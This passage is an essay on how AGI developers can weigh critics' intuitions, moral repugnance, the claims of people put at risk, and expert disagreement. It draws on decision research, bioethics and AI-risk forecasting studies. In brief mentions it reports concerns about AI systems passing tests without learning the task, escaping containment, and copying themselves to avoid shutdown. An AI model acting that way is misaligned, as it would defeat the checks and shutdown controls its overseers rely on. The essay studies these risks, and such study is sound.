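Kahneman and Klein conclude that skilled intuition is the recognition of familiar patterns. They say it requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen, and a chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fighting fires and caring for sick infants provide such an environment. Predicting share prices largely doesn't, because if public information could predict a price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found poor performance among experienced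 stockbrokers but real expertise among test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

Long-term political forecasting also fails the first condition. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over many years and found them no better at long-range prediction than attentive newspaper readers, though experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything by one big idea. Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to foresee. A forecast of how AGI will change the world over several decades looks much like the ones Tetlock's experts did poorly on. This is as much a reason to doubt confident hopes as confident fears, so a developer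 cannot use Tetlock to dismiss his critics and then trust his own sense that things will turn out well.

The strength of an intuition is a poor guide to its reliability. Confidence often depends on how consistent a person's information is, even when that information is poor. Someone who has heard the same poorly supported story from several friends may therefore feel surer than someone with better but less consistent evidence. This could easily happen among critics of AGI or in a company where everyone believes in the product.

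In a review of 136 studies that compared human judgement with mechanical rules, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, the rules did better in 63, the humans did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. But people cannot replace intuition with such a rule when predicting the end of the world, because they lack the many similar cases and the measurable outcome needed to build one.

### Experience close to the problem

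Nobody has had feedback on their intuitions about destroying the world. *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk* (owencb, 2024) accepts that people should be unusually unwilling to trust their gut about existential risk before they have heard the arguments, but adds that they are also unusually likely to forget that they can know something relevant before they can put it into words. It advises them to try to name the feeling, discuss it and write about it. The post is about people who accept the arguments for danger but have gut-level doubts, so the method can lower an estimate of risk as well as raise it.

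An intuition about catastrophe usually combines several judgments, and experience may have trained some of them. A security engineer who has spent years watching attackers get through defences that looked sound has had plenty of feedback on whether a containment plan will hold. Someone who has tested many learning systems may have a good sense of when one has learned to pass the test without learning the task. Neither has had feedback on whether an escaped machine would kill everybody.

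The developer can sometimes estimate the likelihood ratio for the trained part from a person's record. Suppose an engineer gave an opinion on 100 earlier releases. She had a bad feeling about 6 of the 10 that later failed and 9 of the 90 that did not. Her ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.1, or 6. If she has the same feeling about containment, a 5 per cent chance of failure becomes about 24 per cent. The developer must then estimate separately how likely a failure of containment is to become a disaster.

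Skill of this kind may not carry over to a more powerful system. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters facing a blaze in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its supports. The firefighters had real experience of fire but had never had the chance to learn about such a building. Developers are in a similar position with a more powerful system. Kahneman and Klein also observe that people often have skill in one part of their job and none in another part that seems close to it. A financial analyst may judge very well whether a firm will succeed commercially, yet be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Building a system and predicting its effects on the world may likewise be separate skills.

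Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which infected them and confirmed his hunches. A developer could make the opposite mistake and grow more confident that a system is safe by correcting only the failures he can see. The system would look better with every test, but any fault the tests could not reveal would remain.

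### Dread and liking

People's feelings about a new technology depend on more than how dangerous it is. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, both put nuclear power first, while experts on risk put it 20th. But the experts ranked X-rays seventh and the League's members ranked them 22nd, so the lay groups were not more worried about everything.

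In related studies, people rated hazards on many characteristics, and two groups of characteristics stood out. One was dread, which people feel about hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. The other was unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to take effect. Lay people's risk ratings rose with dread in particular, whereas the experts' ratings followed annual deaths fairly closely.

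AGI, as its critics describe it, is about as dreadful and unfamiliar as a technology can be. Many people would probably fear it even if it were safe, so the fear of someone with no relevant experience should have a likelihood ratio not far above 1. But lay people are not merely confused. Those who ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk also guessed that it would kill fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list. They ranked it first because they were thinking about a disastrous year. Deaths in an ordinary year are a poor measure of the risk from a technology that might kill everyone.

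Slovic's other main finding, which is more awkward for developers, is that people who think a technology is very beneficial tend to think it is not very risky, although a technology can be both. Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson (2000) tested whether a general feeling of liking or disliking caused this. The link was stronger when people had to answer quickly and so had less time to reason. In a second experiment, participants read about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Those who read that the benefits were large tended to lower their estimates of the risk, even though they had learned nothing new about it.

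Goertzel may be right about the cures he expects from AGI, but his enthusiasm for them may partly explain why he is calm about the danger. In the same way, a critic's dislike of technology companies could lead them to exaggerate the danger and overlook the cures. One way to check is to compare how each of them felt about earlier technologies with how safe those technologies turned out to be.

### Weighting both sides' intuitions

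*Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?* proposes weighing each side's intuitions by their reliability, which amounts to mixing them into one probability. The weights would depend on what probably caused each intuition, how many people share it, and how accurate each person's past intuitions were. People on each side could help by publishing this information about themselves.

If the critics put the risk at 90 per cent and the developer puts it at 1 per cent, a bystander who gives the critics' estimate a quarter of the weight and the developer's the rest arrives at about 23 per cent. Averaging the estimates is a sensible way to stop a developer from trusting his own intuition and ignoring everyone else's. But if those two weights have to add up to one, the two intuitions determine the whole answer even when both are worthless. A better version would also give weight to the estimate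 the bystander would have made without hearing from either side. If that estimate is 5 per cent and gets 80 per cent of the weight, with 10 per cent each for the developer and the critics, the result is about 13 per cent.

A mixture also cannot exceed the highest figure in it. That limit is reasonable when everyone is reacting to the same facts, but wrong when each person has noticed something different, because several separate signs of trouble can justify more worry than any one observer feels. In that case the developer should multiply likelihood ratios, as in the example of the ten independent critics.

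The proposal also applies to hopes. Goertzel's confidence that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence was, by his own account, an intuition, and one commenter on the post thought his record was a reason to doubt it. The commenter linked to Goertzel's essay about running an AGI company during the dot-com boom, and remarked that he had believed he was close to success in 2001, yet human-level AI still seemed far away in 2012.

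Goertzel's (2001) essay *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* largely supports the commenter. It describes Webmind, a company that once employed 130 people and set out to build the first truly intelligent program. As the parts began to work together, the team thought they were "almost there", but by late 1999 they had decided to rewrite the core from scratch. Near the end of 2000 they again thought they were almost there and ready to start teaching the system, but then found that it had hundreds of settings that affected one another and was hundreds of times too slow to teach. The company ran out of money in April 2001. Webmind announced that it had scheduled the AI for completion in mid-2002, and Goertzel called what he had a "wonderful ¾ finished thinking machine".

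This is a short record, and Goertzel was frank about it. It is fairly good evidence that he could not reliably judge how close he was to success at the time. It is much weaker evidence about his belief that AGI would be benevolent, because Webmind never produced an AGI to test that belief on. It also does little to weaken the case for stopping, because a lower chance of success reduces the expected benefit and the expected harm in the same proportion. The record matters more for his plan to learn from early systems, since the plan requires developers to recognise when a system is getting close to dangerous abilities. Goertzel erred in the safer direction by expecting too much of his system too soon, but someone who makes that mistake may later underestimate how close a system is.

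Critics also have track records. When Yudkowsky suggested in 2000 that Goertzel's company consider stopping its work, its software was nowhere near dangerous. If he thought the company was likely to succeed, his intuition was as premature as Goertzel's. If he meant only that the software would be deadly if it ever worked, the company's failure did not test his view.

A developer who uses this method can still be biased toward his own project, because he chooses the weights. He would do better to have someone outside the dispute choose them, and to agree beforehand on which parts of each person's record count.

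### When an intuition should give way to an argument

Developers often have an argument that a technology is safe and a colleague who is still uneasy about it. *Argument Screens Off Authority* gives a reason why no fixed rule can combine the two. Suppose one piece of evidence alone would justify a probability of 90 per cent, and another alone would justify 9 per cent. Those numbers do not determine what probability the two pieces justify together. In the developers' case, what they should believe depends on whether the argument addresses whatever caused the colleague's unease.

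People should set aside an intuition when they learn that its cause had nothing to do with the danger. If a critic realises that his fear of a project began with a film, and that he would have felt it about any talking machine, then he would have been afraid whether or not this machine was dangerous. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the developer should return to the estimate he had before he heard of the critic's fear. A commenter on the post about strong intuitions was therefore mistaken to suggest that an intuition with a bad cause is evidence *against* the thing feared.

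An intuition should also give way when the argument answers the concern that prompted it. Suppose an engineer feels uneasy and, after some questions, realizes she suspects that the system can reach the internet. If the developer shows her that it has no connection, her unease is no longer evidence of danger. If she still feels uneasy, he should find out whether something else is bothering her before he attributes the feeling to habit.

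An argument deserves less deference when someone trained to judge the danger disagrees with it. A fire commander who feels that a floor is about to give way should get the crew out before looking for the reason, even if the building plans suggest that the floor is sound. He has seen many burning floors, and leaving does little harm compared with staying if he is right. Developers can seldom find anyone with that much practice at judging their kind of danger, but they can often pause briefly while somebody investigates.

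The nurses show how an argument can fail when it leaves out something the person with the intuition has seen. A negative blood test is a good argument that an infant is well, but the test may also be negative early in an infection, so the result did not show that a nurse who had noticed a change in the child was wrong. In the same way, a proof that a design is safe does not show that an engineer is wrong to worry if she has worked with the system for months and may be reacting to something that is not in the design. She may be unable to say what it is if the developer simply asks for her reasons. The researchers learned more from the nurses by going through particular cases. Kahneman and Klein also recommend Klein's "premortem", in which team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. People produce more criticisms when they treat the failure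 as certain, and the exercise lets them raise doubts they might otherwise have kept to themselves.

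## Moral intuitions and the claims of people put at risk

Some people predict no disaster from a technology but object to it because they think the work is wrong in itself. A developer cannot assess such an objection with a likelihood ratio, because no later event would show whether the objector was right. Whether the developer may ignore the objection when the objector cannot explain it is a separate question from how far to trust the objector's forecasts.

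The best-known defence of such objections concerns human cloning. In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, the physician and biochemist Leon Kass (1998) argued that the law should ban the cloning of human beings. He observed that people called the idea revolting but mostly could not say why. He conceded that "revulsion is not an argument", but held that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom that nobody can put fully into words. He said that no argument fully justifies the horror people feel at father-daughter incest, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape or murder, and that nobody thinks the horror suspect for that reason. He therefore placed the whole burden of argument on those who dismiss a widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition.

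The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replied in *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies* (2004) that ordinary reasons explain why most of the acts on the list are wrong. Rape and murder harm people who have not consented, a child cannot consent to sex with her father, and animals suffer. She thought only the treatment of corpses raised a harder question, and she wanted people to reflect on it and argue about it. Kass could answer that these reasons do not capture the full horror of the acts. But a lawmaker or developer only needs to know that the acts are wrong, and the reasons are enough to show that.

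Her other reply is harder to answer. People have felt the same disgust at Jews, at mixed-race couples and at disabled people in public. Kass cannot trust all these reactions without taking a monstrous position, and he gives no way to tell the good ones from the bad. Nussbaum also draws on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, which suggest that disgust is a reaction to contamination and can persist when there is no danger. People will accept a poisonous mushroom once the poison has been removed, but they refuse a sterilised cockroach. She would let lawmakers act on indignation, because it responds to wrongful harm and others can examine the reasons for it.

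Nussbaum's reply works well against banning something on repugnance alone. It is weaker against treating repugnance as a reason to investigate further, as Kass did. He argued that a clone would be the twin of his own parent, that choosing a child's genes turns procreation into manufacture, and that it gives the makers despotic power over the child. Anyone can dispute these claims without sharing his repugnance. BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* describes how critics have ridiculed Kass's phrase as a backward appeal to irrational feeling, but that ridicule does not answer these arguments.

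### What happened to the repugnance at IVF

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, provoked similar reactions before anyone had made it work. Kass, an early opponent, called it an unethical experiment on the unborn child in 1971, because nobody could know in advance that the child would be healthy. The next year he argued that making babies without sex would weaken the support that biological parenthood gives to monogamous marriage. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and public opinion soon became favourable. Lecture notes from about 2013, *Leon Kass, The Wisdom of Repugnance (1997)*, put assisted reproduction at over 1 per cent of American births.

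The objection about health was a prediction that turned out to be largely wrong. IVF pregnancies carry some extra risks, many of them because doctors used to implant several embryos at once, but most of the children are healthy. Kass made the same objection to cloning in 1998 with better evidence. Dolly's creators had transferred 277 nuclei and implanted 29 embryos to get one live lamb. A developer who felt no repugnance could still accept this evidence as a good reason not to clone people.

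Kass did not see people's growing used to IVF as a problem for his argument. He wrote that some repugnances fade, though "not always for the better", and he thought that jokes and films had softened people up for cloning too. He was right that losing a feeling does not prove it was mistaken, but it matters how people lose it. Hearing jokes about clones teaches people nothing about cloning, whereas someone who meets families with IVF children, and finds the children loved and ordinary, learns something about what repelled her. Much of the repugnance at IVF seems to have faded this way, although the fear about marriage is nearly impossible to test, because marriage was changing for many other reasons.

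IVF is also only one case, and it is easy to remember because the old reaction now looks odd. When a repugnance lasts, people come to regard it as ordinary morality instead. Most people recoil from medical experiments on unwilling patients, for example, though some doctors once defended them for the knowledge they produced. IVF shows that a common repugnance may be wrong and may disappear within a generation, but a developer cannot infer from it that the repugnance at his own work is mistaken or will fade.

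### When people cannot say why

Incest was also the subject of the best-known experiment on moral judgements that people cannot defend. In a study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students about a brother and sister who sleep together once. The siblings use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students said it was wrong. When an interviewer challenged their reasons, students mentioned birth defects, remembered the contraception, tried another reason, and often ended by saying that they could not explain it but still thought it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding. Haidt took it as evidence that people usually reach moral judgements by intuition and find reasons afterwards.

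Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman disputed this in 2015. They asked participants whether they believed the story, and many did not believe that the siblings would come to no harm. These participants had a reason for their verdict, but the interviewer had ruled it out. When the researchers set aside participants who rejected the story's assumptions or had some other reason, very few dumbfounded people remained. Cillian McHugh and colleagues did find dumbfounding in experiments published in 2017. They found more of it when they counted people who kept repeating that the act was simply wrong, as well as those who admitted having no reason.

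A developer can easily make the interviewer's mistake. If he tells a critic that his tests have ruled out serious harm and she still says the work is wrong, he may conclude that she has run out of reasons. But she may not believe the tests, in which case her objection is a prediction of harm and he should treat it as one. He can find out by asking whether she would still object if she were sure that nobody would be hurt.

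### Intuitions with suspect causes

The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have argued that we should stop trusting some moral intuitions when we learn what causes them. Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they thought about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people would pull a switch to send it down a track where it kills one person, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Thinking about cases like the footbridge produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion than thinking about cases like the switch. Singer suggested that our ancestors only met violence at close range, so people evolved a revulsion against pushing but not against pulling switches. He argues that the intuition responds to closeness, which makes no moral difference, so it is no evidence that pushing is worse.

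The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the second step is a moral judgement, which no brain scan can supply. He is right, though many people would accept the step on reflection. Singer and Greene are therefore using one intuition to correct another.

The argument also helps a developer less than he might expect. Writing software that may kill strangers in ten years is much more like pulling a switch than pushing a man off a bridge. If Singer is right about evolution, people will feel too little about such an act, so the developer should distrust his own calm. Sunstein (2010), in *Moral Heuristics and Risk*, argues more generally that many moral intuitions are simple rules that work well in most cases but fail when people apply them outside the situations they suit. A new technology often creates such a situation, so its developers' intuitions may fail as well as its critics'.

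The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005) that nobody can do without intuitions, because the reasons for any premise end with something that just seems true. He holds that if something seems true to a person, that person has some reason to believe it unless there are grounds for doubt. A developer who believes that large benefits can justify a small risk to strangers is relying on an intuition too. But in a later paper Huemer accepted that biology and culture distort many intuitions, and he put more trust in abstract ones, such as that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. That standard would give little weight to repugnance at cloning.

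John Rawls described a middle course, which he called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with the moral judgements she is most confident about and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever is less credible, and she continues until her principles and judgements fit together. Suppose a developer accepts the principle that a risk is justified whenever its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, but also thinks it would be wrong to test a dangerous drug secretly on a village, even if the results would save more people than the test would kill. He has to give up the principle, amend it to require consent, or decide that he was wrong about the village.

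Kass's repugnance at cloning can be tested in the same way. If cloning is wrong because a clone shares someone else's genes, the principle also counts against natural twins, unless Kass can explain why it is worse to be the twin of a parent. If it is wrong because people planned the child, much ordinary family planning is wrong too. A principle that survived these tests would give him an argument. If he can't find one, he should become less confident, but he need not drop the judgement at once, since he may not have looked hard enough. Singer objects that this method gives too much weight to the judgements people happen to start with, and two people who start far apart may indeed finish far apart. Still, the method requires the developer to test his own judgements as well as his critic's.

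### Fear as a guide

Hans Jonas wanted fear to have a special place in decisions about technology. His basic rule, according to *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019), was to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He gave a prophecy of doom more weight than a prophecy of bliss because he thought that technology now has effects beyond what anyone can predict.

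A developer who follows this rule should not do so by raising his estimate of the risk. An enormous possible loss already lowers the probability at which he should stop, so if it also leads him to put the probability at 30 per cent instead of 10, he counts the same fact twice. Jonas's rule is easier to defend as a limit on what people may gamble with. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he argued that nobody may stake the existence of humanity to gain a supreme good, though it might be permissible to do so to escape a supreme evil. On this view, Goertzel could not justify a risk of extinction by the diseases AGI would cure, but he might justify it by arguing that humanity will probably destroy itself without AGI.

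The usual objection to Jonas's rule is that it would forbid almost everything, because somebody can prophesy doom about almost anything. The word "genuine" makes this worse, since it covers losses far short of extinction. Kass counted Jonas among the "wise and courageous voices" who had argued against ever cloning a human being, and someone who shared Kass's early fears about IVF could have used the rule against it. The rule can also forbid stopping, because a developer can prophesy that humanity will end without AGI. He must then compare the evidence for each prophecy, as he would have without the rule. The rule does have force against a developer who can offer only benefits in return for the danger.

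Jonas also argued that it is unjust to mock prophets of doom when things turn out well. *Technology, Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his remark that such a prophecy "is made to avert its coming". This defence is fair when people acted on the warning, because the disaster would then not happen whether the warning was sound or needless. It does not apply when nobody acted on the warning and the disaster still did not happen.

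### Joy and Dertouzos on relinquishment

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* that came close to Jonas's position. He feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would let small groups cause mass destruction with things that copy themselves, and he proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He had always believed that his own work on making software more reliable made the world safer. He wrote that if he came to believe the opposite he would be morally obliged to stop, and that he could imagine that day coming. Goertzel later promised to stop if someone gave him a rational argument, whereas Joy's condition was only that his belief change, for whatever reason.

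Michael Dertouzos, director of MIT's computer science laboratory, answered him in MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000). He thought it arrogant to suppose that human logic could anticipate where a technology would lead. His colleagues built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and the American defence department built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying more machines. Both succeeded because they let people share information, which had not been the aim. Even in hindsight, people cannot agree whether cars have been good for society. He added that faster chips are not smarter, and that nobody could yet see the technologies intelligent machines would need. He thought researchers should wait for evidence of danger beyond imagination before stopping their work.

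Dertouzos wanted people to steer by reason, feeling and faith together, and to stay "ready to stop, when danger is imminent". But if people cannot foresee a technology's effects, they cannot know in advance that it will be safe. His examples are nearly all pleasant surprises, and someone could make an equally long list of harmful ones, including asbestos and leaded petrol. Waiting until danger is imminent works only if there are warning signs, and Goertzel's plan to learn from early systems had the same weakness. Dertouzos's observation that intelligent machines were not yet on the horizon was a better reply to Joy, but it applies only while that remains true.

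He also did not say what a developer should do when feeling and reason disagree. He used reason to reject Joy's proposal and mentioned feeling mainly to show that reason was not enough to justify stopping. But a developer might equally feel that he should stop when he has calculated that he should go on. If reason alone is not enough to justify relinquishing a technology, it is hard to see why it should be enough to justify building one.

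### What people notice through emotion

In *Ethical intuitions about risks*, the Dutch philosopher of technology Sabine Roeser grants that intuition is a bad guide to how large a risk is, but thinks it is legitimate, and perhaps unavoidable, to use it in judging whether the risk is morally acceptable. Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that lay people's judgements of risk reflect 18 considerations besides annual deaths, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether those who bear it also benefit, and whether there is an alternative. In *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, Roeser points out that moral philosophers use many of the same considerations to criticise cost-benefit analysis. She argues that people notice them through emotions such as sympathy and indignation, and that experts who look only at expected deaths can miss them.

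She therefore interprets Greene's scans differently. If emotion is involved when people refuse to sacrifice one person for others, that may show only that emotion helps them see what is wrong with it. She cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients whose brain injuries had blunted their emotions. They scored as well as before on intelligence tests and still knew in general that lying and killing were wrong, but they behaved badly in actual situations and took risks in a gambling experiment that other people refused. This is good evidence that people need emotions to act sensibly, but weaker evidence that emotions detect moral facts, because the patients might have lost only their motivation.

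Roeser accepts that emotions can be wrong, and she regards fear and disgust as especially ambiguous. People can still fear flying after seeing statistics that show it is safe. But a survey found that scientists were more worried than the public about some risks of nanotechnology, presumably because they knew more about it. She thinks unease about human-animal hybrids may reflect a reasonable doubt about what we would owe them. Nussbaum is more hostile to disgust, but in *Discussing Disgust*, an interview with Reason, she called anger at wrongdoing and fear for our safety essential to law.

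Madeleine Hayenhjelm objects that Roeser's theory provides no standard for telling when an emotion is right, much as Nussbaum objects to Kass. Roeser (2020), in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, replies that the standard is the moral truth itself, which people can approach only by checking their emotions against facts, logic and other people's points of view. This is not much use as a test, since nobody can inspect the moral truth directly. But in many disputes about risk, the developer does not need a general test. If a resident is angry because a factory's owners will get the profits while her street gets the fumes, the developer can check who gets what. Once someone has noticed the unfairness, the developer can assess it as a reason without sharing her anger.

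Roeser says that enthusiasm for their own inventions can bias developers, and she suggests that they imagine themselves among the possible victims. This might also correct the weak reaction to distant harm that Singer's account would predict. Roeser cites several studies that found people feel little urgency about climate change.

### A claim to be asked

Hayenhjelm argues that learning from objectors' feelings is a poor reason to include the public in the decision. If the aim is moral knowledge, one very perceptive judge might supply all of it, and nobody else would need to take part. She thinks people should have a say because they are affected, and because a decision without them lacks democratic legitimacy. Roeser accepts this reason for including people but also keeps the one based on moral knowledge, and adds that in practice no single judge notices everything.

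A person's claim to a say in a decision does not depend on being right about the facts. If a patient refuses an operation because the surgeon's name is unlucky, her reason is no evidence about whether the operation would help, but the surgeon still may not operate. In the same way, a person whom a project exposes to a risk of death may have a claim to be asked even if her reasons for objecting are poor. Goertzel may have been right that his critics' intuitions were no evidence against his work, but he may still have owed something to the people who would die if he was wrong.

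Requiring consent from everyone put at risk seems to give each of them a veto. If each of 50,000 people in a town independently had a one in 10,000 chance of refusing a project, the chance that nobody refused would be under 1 per cent. For a technology that affects the whole world, unanimous consent is impossible in practice.

Roeser describes a Dutch plan to store carbon dioxide under the town of Barendrecht. Experts told residents there were no risks and dismissed their concerns as emotional. The residents resisted so strongly that the government moved the project to the thinly populated province of Groningen. People there asked why they should accept what others had refused, and politicians gave up before any real discussion took place. The authorities had treated the objectors as having no claim, then treated the refusal as final. Neither response considered people elsewhere whom climate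 change may harm, and who would also be affected if the project stopped.

Those people are why a claim to be asked cannot generally be a veto. If everyone exposed to a risk could forbid it, the residents could block the storage, and the victims of climate change could forbid the emissions the storage was meant to reduce. Hayenhjelm refers to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whose theory avoids this problem. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every set of principles that permits it is one somebody could reasonably reject. Whether a rejection is reasonable depends on how that person's burden would compare with the burdens others would bear under the alternatives. A resident who faces a small risk from stored gas has a weaker objection than someone who would otherwise lose her home to flooding. A person who might be killed so that others can have cheaper software has a very strong objection,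 even if she can express it only as dread.

Giving each person a veto is reasonable when developers can confine the risk to people who accept it, as when they offer a brain implant only to volunteers. They cannot confine the risk of a machine that might kill everybody, and it would be perverse to require less permission because more people are in danger. Doctors treat unconscious patients in an emergency without consent, but they do it for the patient's own benefit and stop if they know the patient would have refused. By that analogy, developers who cannot ask everyone should at least find out what most people would accept. They should also ask the sick, who might want the technology sooner.

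People who do not exist yet cannot consent to a risk. Kass objected that a cloner cannot presume the consent of the future child, but neither can ordinary parents, so a strict rule of prior consent would forbid having children at all. On most views, future people's interests still count, and someone alive now has to speak for them. Critics claim to speak for people who might never be born, while developers claim to speak for those who might otherwise be born into a world with more disease.

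## Deciding when developers and critics still disagree

A developer can take his critics' arguments, intuitions and claims seriously and still disagree with them about how dangerous his work is. Philosophers who study such cases usually begin with epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In an example from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their answers. Neither can fairly use their own answer to show that the other made a mistake, since that relies on the calculation in dispute.

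In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) holds that people should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as their own. He thinks favouring your own answer whenever you disagree with a peer would have an absurd result. After a hundred disagreements, you would believe you had been right in most of them, and were therefore the better judge, even though nobody had ever checked an answer.

Many of a developer's critics know less than he does about the technology. Elga extends his view to people who are better or worse judges than oneself, and *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* accepts his point that the weight given to another person's view should depend on how good a judge she seemed before the dispute. Suppose the developer expects to get nine in ten questions of this kind right and a critic to get seven in ten right, with independent mistakes. The chance that only he is right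 is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, and the chance that only she is right is 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07. He should therefore expect her to be right in about one in five of their disputes. If danger and safety had looked equally likely at the start, he should put the danger at about 21 per cent, even though he is the better judge. If he had good reason to start from 5 per cent, he should put it at about 1.3 per cent after the same disagreement. These figures apply only if he is also the better judge of what the system will do in the world.

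Giving equal weight to peers seems to rule out firm opinions about anything controversial. Elga replies that in real controversies people seldom regard their opponents as peers. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, and each thinks the other is wrong about most of them. A developer could say the same about critics who disagree with him about how fast AI will improve or how machines acquire goals. This is too convenient, because he would be discounting his critics' judgment on the basis of other disputes that are also unsettled.

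Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores what the evidence actually supports. Suppose two engineers study test results that support a 10 per cent risk, and both carelessly arrive at 0.1 per cent. Splitting the difference leaves them at 0.1 per cent, and their agreement makes an unreasonable belief look reasonable. Kelly thinks people should consider both the original evidence and the fact that others read it differently, so someone who read it correctly may change their view less than someone who misread it. On his view, a critic without credentials who finds a real flaw in a safety case has the better-supported opinion, and the developer should move towards it. But each will usually think they are the one who read the evidence correctly, so a developer who cannot tell which of them did does better to give his critics some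 weight.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The peers in philosophers' discussions of disagreement have generally shared their evidence already, but developers and critics often have not. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and the other two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

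For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online. Every two weeks each of them had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

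| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
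| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups hardly converged, and some of the changes in their forecasts had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years explain little of it. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

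The groups disagreed much more about the longer run: when AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group began with the example of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that this difference need not reflect a general preference for theory. Anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, but someone who expects no break can point to the past.

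Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, so a less divided group might have moved more. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier tournament, held in 2022. Specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift and 41 per cent called it complicated.

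By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the specialists and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists had given this an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had no clear relation to how much existential risk they expected. A developer therefore cannot settle the dispute by following whoever has predicted best so far. Still, the superforecasters' larger errors about AI are some evidence against assuming that AI will change slowly.

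The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a different panel about a less extreme event, an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, its survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave this a 2 per cent chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10 per cent chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. A developer trying to bring about the second scenario should pay more attention to the 10 per cent figure, since it is closer to the risk if he succeeds.

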